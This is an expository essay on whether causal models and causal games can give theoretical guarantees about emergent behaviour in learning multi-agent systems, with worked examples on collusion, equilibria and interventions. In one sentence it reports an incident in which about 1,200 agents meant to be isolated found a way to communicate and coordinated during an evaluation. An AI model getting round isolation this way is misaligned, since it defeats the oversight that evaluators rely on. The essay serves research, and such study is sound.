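# Whether causal models can give theoretical guarantees about emergent behaviour in learning multi-agent systems

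## What would a guarantee about emergent behaviour say?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Researchers have applied it to games, traffic signals, pricing and robotics. Each agent adjusts its behaviour to raise its own score, and the group can behave in ways that nobody programmed into any agent. For example, simulated harvesters can exhaust a shared resource, and pricing programs can settle on prices well above the competitive level without communicating.

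Researchers in causal modelling, a separate field with roots in statistics, work out what would happen if someone changed one part of a system and left the rest alone. In *Causal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Grimbly, Shock and Pretorius (2021) proposed combining it with multi-agent reinforcement learning and wrote that causality could provide "strong theoretical guarantees for emergent behaviour". Such a guarantee is a theorem that fixes, bounds or excludes some feature of the agents' joint behaviour under stated assumptions. Whether causal models can supply one depends on the feature and the assumptions.

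### Learning next to other learners

A reinforcement-learning agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions from what it observes. Training changes the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less. In Q-learning, one of the oldest methods, the agent estimates how much reward will follow each pair of state and action. After each step, it moves the estimate for the previous state and the action it took there towards the reward it received plus the highest estimate for the new state. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally tries another at random.

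With several agents the usual model is the Markov game. In the form that *MACIE* (2025) gives, it consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$ for the next state, a reward function $R_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$ for each agent and a discount factor $\gamma$ below one. The joint policy $\pi = (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_N)$ collects everybody's rules. Agent $i$ wants a high value of

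$$V_i^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R_i(s_t, a_{1,t}, \dots, a_{N,t})\right],$$

which depends on the whole of $\pi$, although agent $i$ controls only $\pi_i$.

Hold the other policies fixed for a moment. Agent $i$ then faces an ordinary single-agent problem, in which the next state follows from its own action with probability

$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} P(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s),$$

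where $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of everyone else. Once the others start learning, their $\pi_j$ change, and $P_i$ changes with them. Experience from early in training describes an environment that no longer exists. The field's name for this is non-stationarity, or the moving-target problem. The survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds that the drift comes from the structured learning of the other agents, so it does not behave like random noise that a simple statistical model could approximate. Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2019), in *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed the practical responses, among them central training, communication between agents and explicit models of an opponent's policy.

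### Causal models in one small example

A structural causal model (SCM) has one equation per variable, which computes the variable from its direct causes and a noise term. For example, suppose two shops, A and B, each set a price every day, and B sees A's price before setting its own. We measure the day's demand, $D$, and both prices as differences from their usual levels.

$$D = U_D, \qquad A = D + U_A, \qquad B = D + 0.5A + U_B$$

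The noise terms are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and variance one. Someone who only watches the prices will find that on days when A charges one unit more, B also charges one unit more on average. Half of that difference comes from B's reaction to A, and half from demand, which pushes up both prices.

An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged. If a regulator fixes A's price one unit higher whatever the demand, B's price rises by 0.5. A counterfactual describes what would have happened on a particular day if something had been different. If demand was 1, A charged 2 and B charged 3, the equation for B gives $U_B = 1$. Had A charged 0 that day, B would have charged 2.

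Identification means showing that the available data and the stated assumptions determine a causal quantity uniquely. An analyst who has records of demand and accepts these assumptions can compare days of equal demand and recover the 0.5. Without those records, no amount of price data can identify the effect, because another model produces exactly the same joint distribution of the two prices but a different effect. In that model, A's price is pure noise with variance 2, $B = A + U'_B$ where $U'_B$ has variance 1.5, and the intervention raises B's price by 1.

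The plain SCM is correct only while the agents' policies do not change. The number 0.5 is part of shop B's policy. If B runs a learning algorithm and somebody fixes A's price for a year, B will retrain on the new situation and the 0.5 may change. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) deals with this, as earlier work on causal games does, by adding mechanism variables, each of which stands for the rule that sets another variable, such as an agent's policy. A rationality relation then states which policies an agent may adopt given all the other mechanism variables, for example only those that maximise its expected utility.

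### Emergent behaviour as something one can measure

A theorem needs a precise object, and "the group did something unexpected" does not supply one. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, offer a formal definition. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be a yes-or-no test of behaviour. A property is emergent when

$$\mathcal{F}(\pi) \neq \mathcal{F}(\pi_1) \wedge \cdots \wedge \mathcal{F}(\pi_N),$$

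that is, when the verdict on the joint policy differs from the verdict one gets by testing each policy alone and requiring all of them to pass. One of their test environments has two agents that start on either side of a bottleneck, each with a target on the far side. Either agent would reach its target if it had the grid to itself. If the two block each other, every single policy passes and the pair fails.

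The formula works where a test makes sense for one agent alone, which is often not the case. For example, a pricing policy that reacts to a rival's last price has no price level without a rival. More generally, we can use any quantity $\Phi(\pi)$ computable from the joint policy, or from the trajectories of states, actions and rewards it generates. The behaviour is emergent if, after training, $\Phi$ takes a value that no single agent's reward or design specifies. A guarantee restricts the values that $\Phi$ can take.

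Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, show what such quantities look like. Their agents collect apples that regrow faster when more apples remain nearby and never regrow in a patch that the agents have picked clean, at least until the episode ends. An agent can also fire a beam that removes another from play for 25 steps. If $R^i$ is agent $i$'s total reward in an episode, the equality of the group is

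$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |R^i - R^j|}{2N \sum_{i} R^i},$$

which equals 1 when all collect the same amount and $1/N$ when one agent takes everything. Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect their rewards, so a group that strips the field early scores low. Two further measures cover total reward and the time agents spend free of the beam.

Over training, total reward and sustainability fell and then recovered, while the time free of the beam rose at first and later declined. Apples stayed plentiful for about 900 episodes. Then the agents became so efficient at harvesting that they exhausted the stock in every episode, and at the low point they collected less than half of what they had when moving at random. The yield recovered from around episode 1,500 because the agents had learned to knock one another out of play, so fewer of them were picking at any one time.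 A single agent alone on a map had learned to harvest sustainably, so the collapse was a property of the group. A theorem about the emergent behaviour of these agents must also name a time, because "the stock runs out" would be true at episode 1,200 but false much later.

Tacit collusion has a measure of its own. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning agents in a simulated market with two sellers, where each seller picks one of 15 prices and sees only the two prices of the previous round. Their collusion index is

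$$CI = \frac{\bar p - p^{NE}}{p^{M} - p^{NE}}.$$

Here $\bar p$ is the long-run average price, $p^M$ (about 1.925) is the monopoly price, and $p^{NE}$ (about 1.473) is the price at the one-round Nash equilibrium, where neither seller gains by changing only its own price. After training, the index averaged 0.67. The experimenters then switched learning off and paired each agent with one from another training run, and the index fell by 80 per cent, to 0.13. The high prices were a property of the pair, so nobody could have inferred them from either policy alone. Something similar may happen outside simulations. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a finding that margins in German petrol retailing rose after both firms in a local duopoly had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had.

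The harvesters and the sellers trained together. Emergence can also appear among models whose training is over. Altmann and colleagues study this case by training their agents separately and then running them side by side, as a factory might with machines from different vendors. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers an incident that involved OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and coordinated during an evaluation. The two settings differ mathematically, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes the difference in terms of dynamical systems. With non-adaptive agents, only the actions and the state of the environment vary over time. With adaptive agents, the strategies also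 vary, driven by the learning algorithms and their settings. A theorem about finished models can therefore take the policies as given, whereas a theorem about joint training has to account for how the policies arise.

### What the 2021 paper contains

Grimbly and colleagues presented their paper, a short review meant to motivate research, as a poster at a NeurIPS workshop on causal inference in sequential decision making. They promise guarantees for emergent behaviour in their abstract, but in the body they use the phrase only twice in passing, once about human communication and once in a list of topics that might benefit from causal methods of transfer and imitation.

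The central construction starts from a Dec-POMDP (decentralised partially observable Markov decision process), a Markov game in which all agents share one reward and each sees only its own observations. Grimbly and colleagues rewrite every probability in the Dec-POMDP as a deterministic function with an independent noise term. The next state, for example, becomes $S_{t+1} = f(S_t, A^1_t, A^2_t, U_{S_t})$. They then treat the result as a multi-agent causal model, an older formalism that gives each agent a causal graph over the variables it can access and marks which of those it shares with other agents.

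Their worked example has four road intersections. Each controls its own lights, measures traffic only on the adjacent roads, and tries to minimise total traffic. Intersection 1 shares observations with intersections 2 and 3, but 2 and 3 share none with each other, and the causal model represents this pattern explicitly. The example includes no simulation and no result about the congestion that four learning controllers would produce.

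The paper has six formal definitions and no theorem or proof. The rewriting could not have supplied a theorem about emergence by itself, because it applies to any Dec-POMDP and so excludes no joint behaviour that the original model allows. Grimbly and colleagues also point out that multi-agent causal models, unlike the usual models of multi-agent reinforcement learning, lack an explicit formal account of the learning process, which produces the emergent behaviour in joint training. The shared reward also limits the paper's scope, since neither the harvesters nor the rival sellers have one, though Grimbly and colleagues note that their formalism could cover agents without it.

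The paper cites real results from single-agent causal reinforcement learning, such as bounds on how well a policy will perform under new conditions. On a charitable reading, the abstract extrapolates from these results to groups of agents. This is reasonable as a research programme, but the single-agent results do not automatically carry over when part of the environment is another learner's changing policy.

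### Six kinds of guarantee

Write $\pi(L, \theta_0, I)$ for the joint policy that emerges when agents with learning algorithm $L$ train from starting point $\theta_0$ under intervention $I$. A complete guarantee would have the form

$$\Phi\big(\pi(L, \theta_0, I)\big) \in \mathcal{B} \quad \text{for all } L \in \mathcal{L},\ \theta_0 \in \Theta_0,\ I \in \mathcal{I},$$

perhaps with some stated probability. Almost everything of interest lies in how large the three sets are.

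The pricing study contains a very small guarantee. Each frozen pair has only 225 possible states, so one can follow its play from every one of them. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, all starting prices lead to the same long-run pattern. Play in such a pair is certain to return to that pattern after any one-off disturbance of prices. This result covers every starting price and every intervention of that type, but only for one finished pair, and it implies nothing about the next pair to come out of training.

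Causal models most directly support theorems that one part of a system cannot affect another. In a causal graph, arrows run from each cause to its effects. If no chain of arrows leads from $X$ to $Y$, then no intervention on $X$ changes the distribution of $Y$, whatever the equations are. Including every arrow is difficult. Intersections 2 and 3 share no observations, but cars can travel from one to the other through intersection 1, and the policy learned at intersection 1 depends on the traffic there during training. If the graph includes all such routes and still has no chain of arrows from $X$ to $Y$, the theorem holds for every algorithm and every starting point. It shows only that $X$ does not influence $Y$, and does not describe what the agents will do.

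A theorem may instead establish that a unique outcome exists. If two sellers follow the pricing rules $a = 1 + 0.5b$ and $b = 1 + 0.5a$, their prices are consistent only at $a = b = 2$. With $a = 1 + b$ and $b = 1 + a$, no pair of prices is consistent, and if each seller copies the other's price, infinitely many pairs are. In the framework of Jørgensen and colleagues, the equations for the agents' policies can be circular in the same way, and each solution gives its own distribution over behaviour. A uniqueness theorem makes assumptions about the agents' utilities and rationality relations but not about the learning algorithm or its starting point, so it does not establish that training reaches the solution. Uniqueness also has to be established separately for interventions, because a game with one equilibrium can have three after a rule change, and the model then gives no single prediction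 of the change's effect.

Sometimes uniqueness is unnecessary, because one can show that every equilibrium has the property in question. Such a result covers any algorithm and any starting point, provided that training ends at an equilibrium, which is a demanding condition. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of agents, and in 1,023 of them at least one agent could have earned more by switching to a better reply against its partner's frozen policy. The optimal deviation raised profit by 17.5 per cent on average. A theorem about exact Nash equilibria would therefore have covered at most one pair. The figure depends on how one counts equilibria, since Calvano and colleagues, whose market Lopes de Moraes and De Losso replicated, reported that about half of their own sessions reached a Nash equilibrium along the path of play. A theorem about approximate equilibria would cover more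 cases, generally with looser bounds.

Convergence theorems are about training, so they specify the algorithm, its settings and the starting point. For a single agent, Q-learning converges to an optimal policy under modest conditions, but with several agents, as Hammond and colleagues note, the same rule can cycle. Even when policies settle, behaviour may not. About 60 per cent of the frozen pricing pairs held constant prices, and the rest repeated a cycle of prices. Convergence alone also does not determine what the agents converge to. But if training from a given set of starting points converges to some equilibrium, and every equilibrium has the property, then the trained group has the property. An intervention on the environment during training requires a new proof, because the agents then learn in a different game.

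For large groups one may want a theorem that a simpler, high-level model is faithful to the detailed one. Jørgensen and colleagues state the requirement as an equation between distributions,

$$\mathbb{P}_{S(\widetilde{\mathcal{M}};\, y)}\big(\tau(V)\big) = \mathbb{P}_{S(\widetilde{\mathcal{M}}^*;\, \omega(y))}\big(V^*\big).$$

On the left, we intervene on the detailed model with $y$, solve it and summarise the outcome with $\tau$. On the right, we translate the intervention with $\omega$, apply it to the simple model and solve that. The two results must match for every intervention in $\mathcal{I}$, the set that $\omega$ can translate, so whether a model is faithful depends on $\mathcal{I}$. A model that is faithful for price changes may fail for a change in the number of sellers. The equation compares the solutions of the two models, not the path that training takes. Jørgensen and colleagues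 prove conditions under which no non-trivial agent appears at the higher level, but leave to future work a theory of when one does.

Identification theorems establish that an observer can determine the effect of an intervention from a certain type of data, together with a causal graph or similar assumptions. The theorem need not mention a training algorithm, but the data depend on the one the agents used. Records from agents that were still learning mix many versions of each policy, and records from frozen agents give effects that hold while the agents stay frozen. Even when an effect is known perfectly, its explanation can remain uncertain. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced one seller to cut its price for a single round, the rival's price fell in 1,013 of 1,024 pairs, which earlier researchers had read as punishment for undercutting. When they forced a price increase instead, the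 rival's price fell in 960 pairs. Both effects are certain, since the experimenters made the changes, but both fit a simpler explanation, that each pair drifts back to its habitual prices after any disturbance.

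## How do causal games model agents that respond to one another?

A causal game treats each agent's policy, such as shop B's way of setting its price, as a variable that depends on the rules of the game and on the other agents' policies. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), Hammond, Fox and colleagues built the formalism from multi-agent influence diagrams, which Daphne Koller and Brian Milch had devised as a compact way to write down and solve games.

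### From influence diagrams to causal games

A multi-agent influence diagram is a directed graph without cycles, whose nodes are decision, utility and chance variables. Each decision belongs to an agent, and each agent tries to maximise the expected sum of its own utilities. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the agent observes the variable before deciding. The model includes a probability distribution for each chance and utility variable given its parents, the variables with arrows into it, but the agents choose the distributions for their own decisions.

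Hammond and colleagues use a job market as their running example. A worker, who is hard-working or lazy with equal probability, decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system, which has data on the worker's education but not their temperament, then decides whether to offer them a job. A job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, while going to university reduces their payoff by 1 if they are hard-working and by 2 if they are lazy. The firm gains 3 if it hires a hard worker, loses 2 if it hires a lazy one and loses 1 if it rejects a hard worker. The diagram has an arrow from temperament to education and one from education to the hiring decision, but none from temperament to the hiring decision.

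A decision rule $\pi_D$ gives the probability of each choice for everything that the agent might observe, and an agent's policy consists of its decision rules. Once all agents have policies, the joint distribution of all the variables is

$$\Pr{}^{\pi}(\mathbf{v}) = \prod_{V \notin \mathbf{D}} \Pr(v \mid \mathrm{pa}_V) \prod_{D \in \mathbf{D}} \pi_D(d \mid \mathrm{pa}_D),$$

where $\mathbf{D}$ is the set of decisions and $\mathrm{pa}_V$ stands for the values of $V$'s parents. An influence diagram only has to get these probabilities right. It is a causal game if its arrows also represent causes, whichever policies the agents choose. One can then work out what happens when somebody forces the worker to go to university, by replacing a single factor in the product.

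Counterfactuals require a noise term for every variable, as in an SCM. In a game, however, agents choose only the probability of each action, and infinitely many deterministic functions of a noise term produce the same probabilities. These functions can imply different conclusions about what an agent would have done, so Hammond and colleagues adopt the convention that an agent's random draws are independent across different decision rules and different observations.

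### Policies as variables

The diagram leaves out how the agents arrive at their policies. Hammond and colleagues therefore extend it to a mechanised graph, which adds a mechanism variable for each original variable. For a decision $D$, this is the decision rule, $\Pi_D$. For any other variable $V$, it is the parameters of $V$'s distribution, $\Theta_V$, such as the share of hard workers or the size of a payoff. Further arrows run into each decision rule from the mechanisms the agent considers when choosing that rule.

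Write $r_D$ for the rationality relation at $D$, which picks out the acceptable decision rules. If agent $i$ plays best responses, then

$$\pi_D \in r_D \iff \pi_D \in \arg\max_{\hat\pi_D}\ \mathbb{E}_{(\hat\pi_D,\, \pi_{-D})}\Big[\sum_{U \in \mathbf{U}^i} U\Big],$$

where $\pi_{-D}$ stands for all the other decision rules and $\mathbf{U}^i$ for agent $i$'s utilities. It is a relation and not a function because an agent may have several equally good rules, though there must always be at least one. A rational outcome is a set of policies that satisfies every relation at once. When each agent makes a single decision and plays best responses, the rational outcomes are exactly the Nash equilibria.

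A small game with numerical actions makes this concrete. Two agents each choose a number without seeing the other's choice, so that a policy is just a number. Agent 1 maximises

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}a_1^2 + a_1(u_1 + 2a_2)$$

and agent 2 maximises

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}a_2^2 + a_2(u_2 - 2a_1).$$

Setting the derivatives to zero gives the best responses $a_1 = u_1 + 2a_2$ and $a_2 = u_2 - 2a_1$. Agent 1 wants to do more when agent 2 does more, whereas agent 2 wants to do less when agent 1 does more. Only one pair of numbers satisfies both equations:

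$$a_1 = \frac{u_1 + 2u_2}{5}, \qquad a_2 = \frac{u_2 - 2u_1}{5}.$$

With $u_1 = u_2 = 1$, the equilibrium is $(0.6, -0.2)$.

Causal modellers normally assume that mechanisms are independent, so changing one leaves the others unchanged. This assumption fails for the policies of strategic agents. The parameter $u_1$ appears only in agent 1's payoff, but if it rises, agent 1 changes its policy, which gives agent 2 a reason to change its own. Causal games instead apply the assumption to the rationality relations, which specify how each agent chooses its policy in response to the other mechanisms. The policies may change, but these relations stay the same unless somebody intervenes on them directly.

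The mechanised graph can also contain cycles, although the original diagram cannot. A cycle arises when agent 1's policy depends on agent 2's and agent 2's depends on agent 1's. As with the two sellers whose pricing rules refer to each other, the cycle only requires the policies to be consistent and does not represent a sequence of events in time.

### What the graph alone can establish

Not every mechanism matters to every agent. For instance, once we know the hiring system's policy, the firm's payoffs make no difference to what the worker should do. Hammond and colleagues call a mechanism relevant to a decision rule if changing that mechanism alone can change the set of acceptable rules. They prove that relevance can be tested using only the diagram.

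The test relies on d-separation, a standard way to read off a causal graph whether two variables must be independent once we know the values of certain others. Draw each mechanism variable as an extra parent of its own variable, with no arrows among the mechanisms. Suppose that agent $i$ plays best responses and that decision $D$ can influence at least one of its utilities. The mechanism of $V$ is then relevant to agent $i$'s rule for $D$ if and only if d-separation leaves it connected to either of these:

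- the utilities of agent $i$ that lie downstream of $D$, given $D$ and what the agent observes
- what the agent observes, given nothing else

A mechanism connected to the utilities can change how good an action is. A connection to the observations matters because a best response only has to be good in situations that occur. If there were no hard workers, any rule for what hard workers should do would count as a best response, so the share of hard workers is relevant to the worker's rule. It stops being relevant under subgame perfection, a stricter relation that also requires sensible choices in situations that never arise.

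The test is sound and complete. If it finds no connection, the mechanism is irrelevant whatever numbers we put into the diagram. If it finds one, the mechanism matters for some numbers, but not necessarily for those in the game being studied. Hammond and colleagues also describe how to derive similar tests for other rationality relations by finding the smallest set of probabilities that determines the agent's choice.

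Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in every finite game if agents can draw a complete plan at random before play begins. Agents in a causal game instead randomise separately at each decision, so some games have no equilibrium. An equilibrium always exists if every agent has sufficient recall, which means that a graph of the agent's own decision rules has no cycle. The graph has an arrow from one rule to another wherever the choice of the first can affect which choice of the second is optimal.

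Agents that remember everything they have seen and done always meet the condition, and some forgetful agents do too. The condition should be checked for reinforcement learners, because they often act on a short memory. The pricing agents of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, for example, saw only the previous round.

### What the modeller has to assume

Causal games require a correct causal diagram, as any causal model does. By default, each variable must also have a finite number of possible values. The game with $u_1$ and $u_2$ has continuous actions, so the existence theorem does not cover it, and we had to solve it directly. For counterfactuals, Hammond and colleagues also assume that each variable has its own independent noise, which rules out hidden common causes.

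Causal games also assume a common prior, which means that all agents know the parameters of the game. The worker and the firm both know that half of all workers are lazy, and they know each other's payoffs. Reinforcement learners usually start without this knowledge and learn only from their own rewards, so they may not reach the outcome the model predicts. Settable systems, an older framework, instead include the agents' optimisation procedure in the model.

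The choice of rationality relation can change what the model predicts, even when the agents and their payoffs stay the same. In another example from Hammond and colleagues, one warehouse robot moves quickly or slowly, and a second robot sees this and decides whether to patrol for breakages. Under Nash equilibrium, even with subgame perfection, the first robot need not move quickly, because the second robot's best policy gives the first a payoff of 2 at either speed. But if each robot must also allow for a tiny chance that the other makes a mistake, moving quickly becomes strictly better, so the first robot does so in every rational outcome.

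A looser relation could require only that no agent can gain more than some $\epsilon$ by deviating. The pricing agents were mostly some way from best responses, so a relation that fits them would need a large $\epsilon$ and would generally allow more outcomes. In the extreme case, the assumption rules nothing out. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that every variable counts as a best-responding agent if its utility is constant, since all its policies are then equally good. A guarantee derived from best responses therefore depends on knowing the agents' utilities independently of the behaviour one wants to predict.

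In *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025) turn a causal model without cycles into a game of possible moves that has no utilities. They prove when a group of agents could have prevented an outcome, provided that the others act as the causal model prescribes. Leaving out utilities avoids assumptions about rationality, but the method then shows what a group can do without predicting what it will do.

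### When there are several equilibria

The job market has three types of Nash equilibrium.

- The worker never goes to university, and the hiring system offers a job to anyone without a degree. The worker's expected payoff is 5.
- Lazy workers stay away and hard workers go half of the time. The system hires everyone with a degree and four fifths of those without, and the worker's expected payoff is 4.
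- Everyone goes and everyone gets a job, because the system would hire at most three fifths of those without a degree. The worker's expected payoff is 3.5.

The model does not determine which of these will occur, so Hammond and colleagues define the answer to a question as the set of answers across all rational outcomes. Observations can narrow the set. If we see a worker at university, we can rule out the equilibrium in which nobody goes, and the expected payoff is 3.5 or 4. If we learn that the worker's policy is always to go, the expected payoff is 3.5.

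One can summarise a set of outcomes by its highest or lowest value, or by whether a statement holds in at least one outcome or in all of them. A guarantee requires the statement to hold in all of them, for example that setting $X$ raises agent $i$'s payoff in every Nash equilibrium. One can also assign probabilities to the outcomes and average over them, but the average depends on the probabilities chosen.

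A case study of the British home-insurance market by Hammond and colleagues shows that a causal game's prediction can depend on the weights given to its possible outcomes. The Financial Conduct Authority, a regulator, proposed to ban insurers from charging existing customers more than new ones, and expected fewer customers to switch as a result. In the model, two insurers each charge new customers £206, which is their cost, and existing customers £244. Switching costs an active customer £38, so at these prices active customers are indifferent between staying and leaving. The model has four possible outcomes before the ban, in which 0, 28.8, 43.2 or 72 per cent of all customers switch, and two after it, in which 0 or 43.2 per cent switch. Hammond and colleagues weight the outcomes equally in each case and conclude that the ban reduces switching by 14.4 percentage points. Without the weights,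 the model doesn't show whether the ban reduces switching, which could also rise from 0 to 43.2 per cent.

The list of equilibria is also doubtful. If active customers left at £244, their insurer would earn more by charging £243 and keeping them, so only the outcome without switching is an equilibrium before the ban. The prices listed for after the ban are £288 for the first insurer and £250 for the second. If the first insurer's customers stay, the second can raise its price to £295 without losing anyone. If they leave, the first can keep them by charging £287. A claim about all equilibria requires a correct list of them, and that was hard to produce even for this simple game with three agents.

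Analysts sometimes study just one equilibrium. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025), a review that finds practical applications of causal games still limited, analyses one of the eight Nash equilibria of a deterrence game. In that equilibrium, the defender's expected payoff is 1 when it chooses to issue an explicit threat, but 0 if its allies force it to issue one whether it is strong or weak. These payoffs are exact for that equilibrium, but a guarantee would also have to cover the other seven.

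### Before or after the agents choose

An intervention can have quite different effects depending on whether the agents can respond to it. Hammond and colleagues call an intervention post-policy if the agents have already settled on their policies and do not revise them. To model this, one solves the original game and then changes the variable. A pre-policy intervention is one the agents know about when they choose their policies, so one changes the mechanism first and then solves the new game. The distinction depends on what the agents know when they choose their policies, not on the order of events in the game.

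In the game with two numbers, raising $u_1$ from 1 to 2 amounts to paying agent 1 a subsidy of 1 for every unit of $a_1$. If neither agent adapts, both actions stay the same and agent 1 collects more. If only agent 1 adapts, $a_2$ stays at $-0.2$ and agent 1 chooses $2 + 2 \cdot (-0.2) = 1.6$. If both adapt, agent 2 lowers its action as agent 1 raises its own, so they reach the new equilibrium $(0.8, -0.6)$.

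| Who adapts to the change | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | Agent 1's payoff | Agent 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before the change) | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Nobody | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Only agent 1 | 1.6 | −0.2 | 1.28 | 0.42 |
| Only agent 2 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Both | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.32 | 0.18 |

If only agent 2 learns of the change to $u_1$, it keeps its policy, because $u_1$ is not in its payoff and agent 1 has not changed its own policy. This matches the relevance test, under which $u_1$ can affect agent 2's policy only through agent 1's.

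The game has a single equilibrium, so the question about every equilibrium has a definite answer. When both agents adapt, raising $u_1$ from 1 to 2 increases agent 1's payoff only to 0.32, well below the 0.78 calculated with frozen policies. A regulator who wanted $a_1$ to reach 1.6 and accounted only for agent 1's response would set $u_1$ to 2, but $a_1$ would reach only 0.8 because agent 2 also adapts. Reaching 1.6 requires $u_1 = 6$.

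For trained agents, a post-policy intervention corresponds to changing the environment after training. A pre-policy intervention corresponds to changing the environment and then training the agents from scratch, provided that training ends at a rational outcome. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses pre-policy interventions to guide a group of learning agents towards a desired outcome.

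In the job market example, the effect of forcing the worker to go to university is less predictable if the hiring system is not told. In the equilibrium where nobody goes, the system may treat a degree in any way, because no worker has one. The worker's expected payoff could therefore be anything from −1.5 to 3.5. If the system is told, it hires everyone and the expected payoff is 3.5.

In every game, if an agent's whole policy is a best response, secretly replacing it with another policy the agent could have chosen is guaranteed not to raise that agent's expected payoff, because otherwise the original would not have been a best response. Announcing the replacement can raise the payoff, because other agents can respond to it. Suppose a lottery sends half of all workers to university and the firm knows this. A degree then carries no information about temperament, the system hires everyone,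 and the worker's expected payoff is 4.25. That is more than in two of the three types of equilibrium but less than the 5 that workers get when nobody studies, so whether the lottery benefits the worker depends on which equilibrium it is compared with.

### Changes that only some agents see

In Hammond and colleagues' framework, either all agents see an intervention before choosing or none do. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) allows each agent to see a different subset of the changes. It first shows that four operations are enough to build any intervention: changing how an ordinary variable gets its value, changing a mechanism variable, adding a variable and removing one. This result is not very deep, because one can always add every variable of the new game and remove every variable of the old one.

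Their second theorem shows that, however the changes are distributed among the agents, there is a sequence of operations that includes, for each agent, a stage at which the game is exactly as that agent sees it. The proof constructs this sequence by taking the agents one at a time, undoing the changes the previous agent saw and applying those the next one sees. To answer a question, one solves the current game at each stage and fixes the policies of the agents who will see no further changes. For example, if only agent 1 sees the rise in $u_1$, one solves the original game, fixes agent 2 at −0.2, raises $u_1$ and lets agent 1 respond with 1.6. The general method is computationally intractable, so it is practical only for small or simply structured games.

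The order of the stages also reflects an assumption about what the agents know about each other. Agent 1 chooses 1.6 because it knows agent 2 has not heard of the change. If agent 1 wrongly thought agent 2 had heard, it would choose 0.8.

Mishra and colleagues apply the method to taxes and rewards in the prisoner's dilemma. Each prisoner serves one year if both cooperate and two years if both defect. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other serves five years. Both prisoners defect in the only equilibrium. A designer who wants them to spend as long as possible in jail can raise the sentence for mutual defection to three years each. Defecting is still each prisoner's best response, so their combined sentence rises from four years to six, whether or not they know about the change.

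A promised reward can have the same perverse effect if only one prisoner hears of it. In one case, Alice is told that both will go free if both cooperate, but the offer is withdrawn before Bob chooses. In the game Alice sees, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium alongside mutual defection. If she picks between the two at random while Bob defects, their expected total sentence is 4.5 years. Mishra and colleagues claim the same result for a genuine reward hidden from Bob, but their procedure does not support this because it first fixes Bob's policy at defection, and Alice's best response is then to defect.

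They also treat commitment, in which one agent fixes its policy before the game begins, as an intervention on that agent's decision rule. In their example the leader chooses T or B and the follower L or R, with these payoffs (the leader's first):

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| B | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

T is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so without commitment the leader plays T, the follower plays L, and the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to B and the follower knows, the follower switches to R and the leader gets 3. If the commitment to B is secret, the follower stays at L and the leader gets 1 under the payoffs Mishra and colleagues give, although they report 2. A payoff of 1 fits the rule that a secret replacement never helps. Commitment also helps in the game with two numbers. At the original $u_1 = u_2 = 1$, agent 1 can announce $a_1 = 1/3$, agent 2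 responds with $1/3$, and agent 1's payoff rises from 0.18 to 0.5.

The leader can do better still by committing to a random choice. If it plays T half of the time, the follower still prefers R and the leader expects 3.5. Mishra and colleagues calculate that the best commitment is to play T two thirds of the time, for an expected payoff of about 3.67. At exactly two thirds, however, the follower is indifferent between L and R, and if it picks L, the leader expects only 1.67. To guarantee a payoff close to 3.67 whichever best response the follower picks, the leader has to play T slightly less than two thirds of the time. The follower then strictly prefers R, and the leader's expected payoff falls only slightly.

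## Will learning agents reach the equilibrium that the model predicts?

Jørgensen and colleagues solve for the agents' policies using equations that do not include a learning rate or a starting point, so their prediction is the same however the agents train. But the agents' actual behaviour can depend on both, even in the small game where two agents each choose a number.

### Two games with one equilibrium each

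In that game the best responses were $a_1 = u_1 + 2a_2$ and $a_2 = u_2 - 2a_1$. Call the coefficients 2 and −2 the couplings. With $u_1 = u_2 = 1$, the only equilibrium is $(0.6, -0.2)$. Suppose now that neither agent solves for its best response. Each repeatedly moves its number a little in the direction that raises its own payoff, which is the principle behind policy-gradient methods in reinforcement learning. With step size $\eta$, both update at the same time:

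$$a_1 \leftarrow a_1 + \eta\,(1 + 2a_2 - a_1), \qquad a_2 \leftarrow a_2 + \eta\,(1 - 2a_1 - a_2).$$

Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the distances of the two numbers from their equilibrium values. One step turns $d_1$ into $(1-\eta)d_1 + 2\eta d_2$ and $d_2$ into $(1-\eta)d_2 - 2\eta d_1$. If we square both and add them, the cross terms cancel, so each step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by

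$$(1-\eta)^2 + 4\eta^2 = 1 - 2\eta + 5\eta^2.$$

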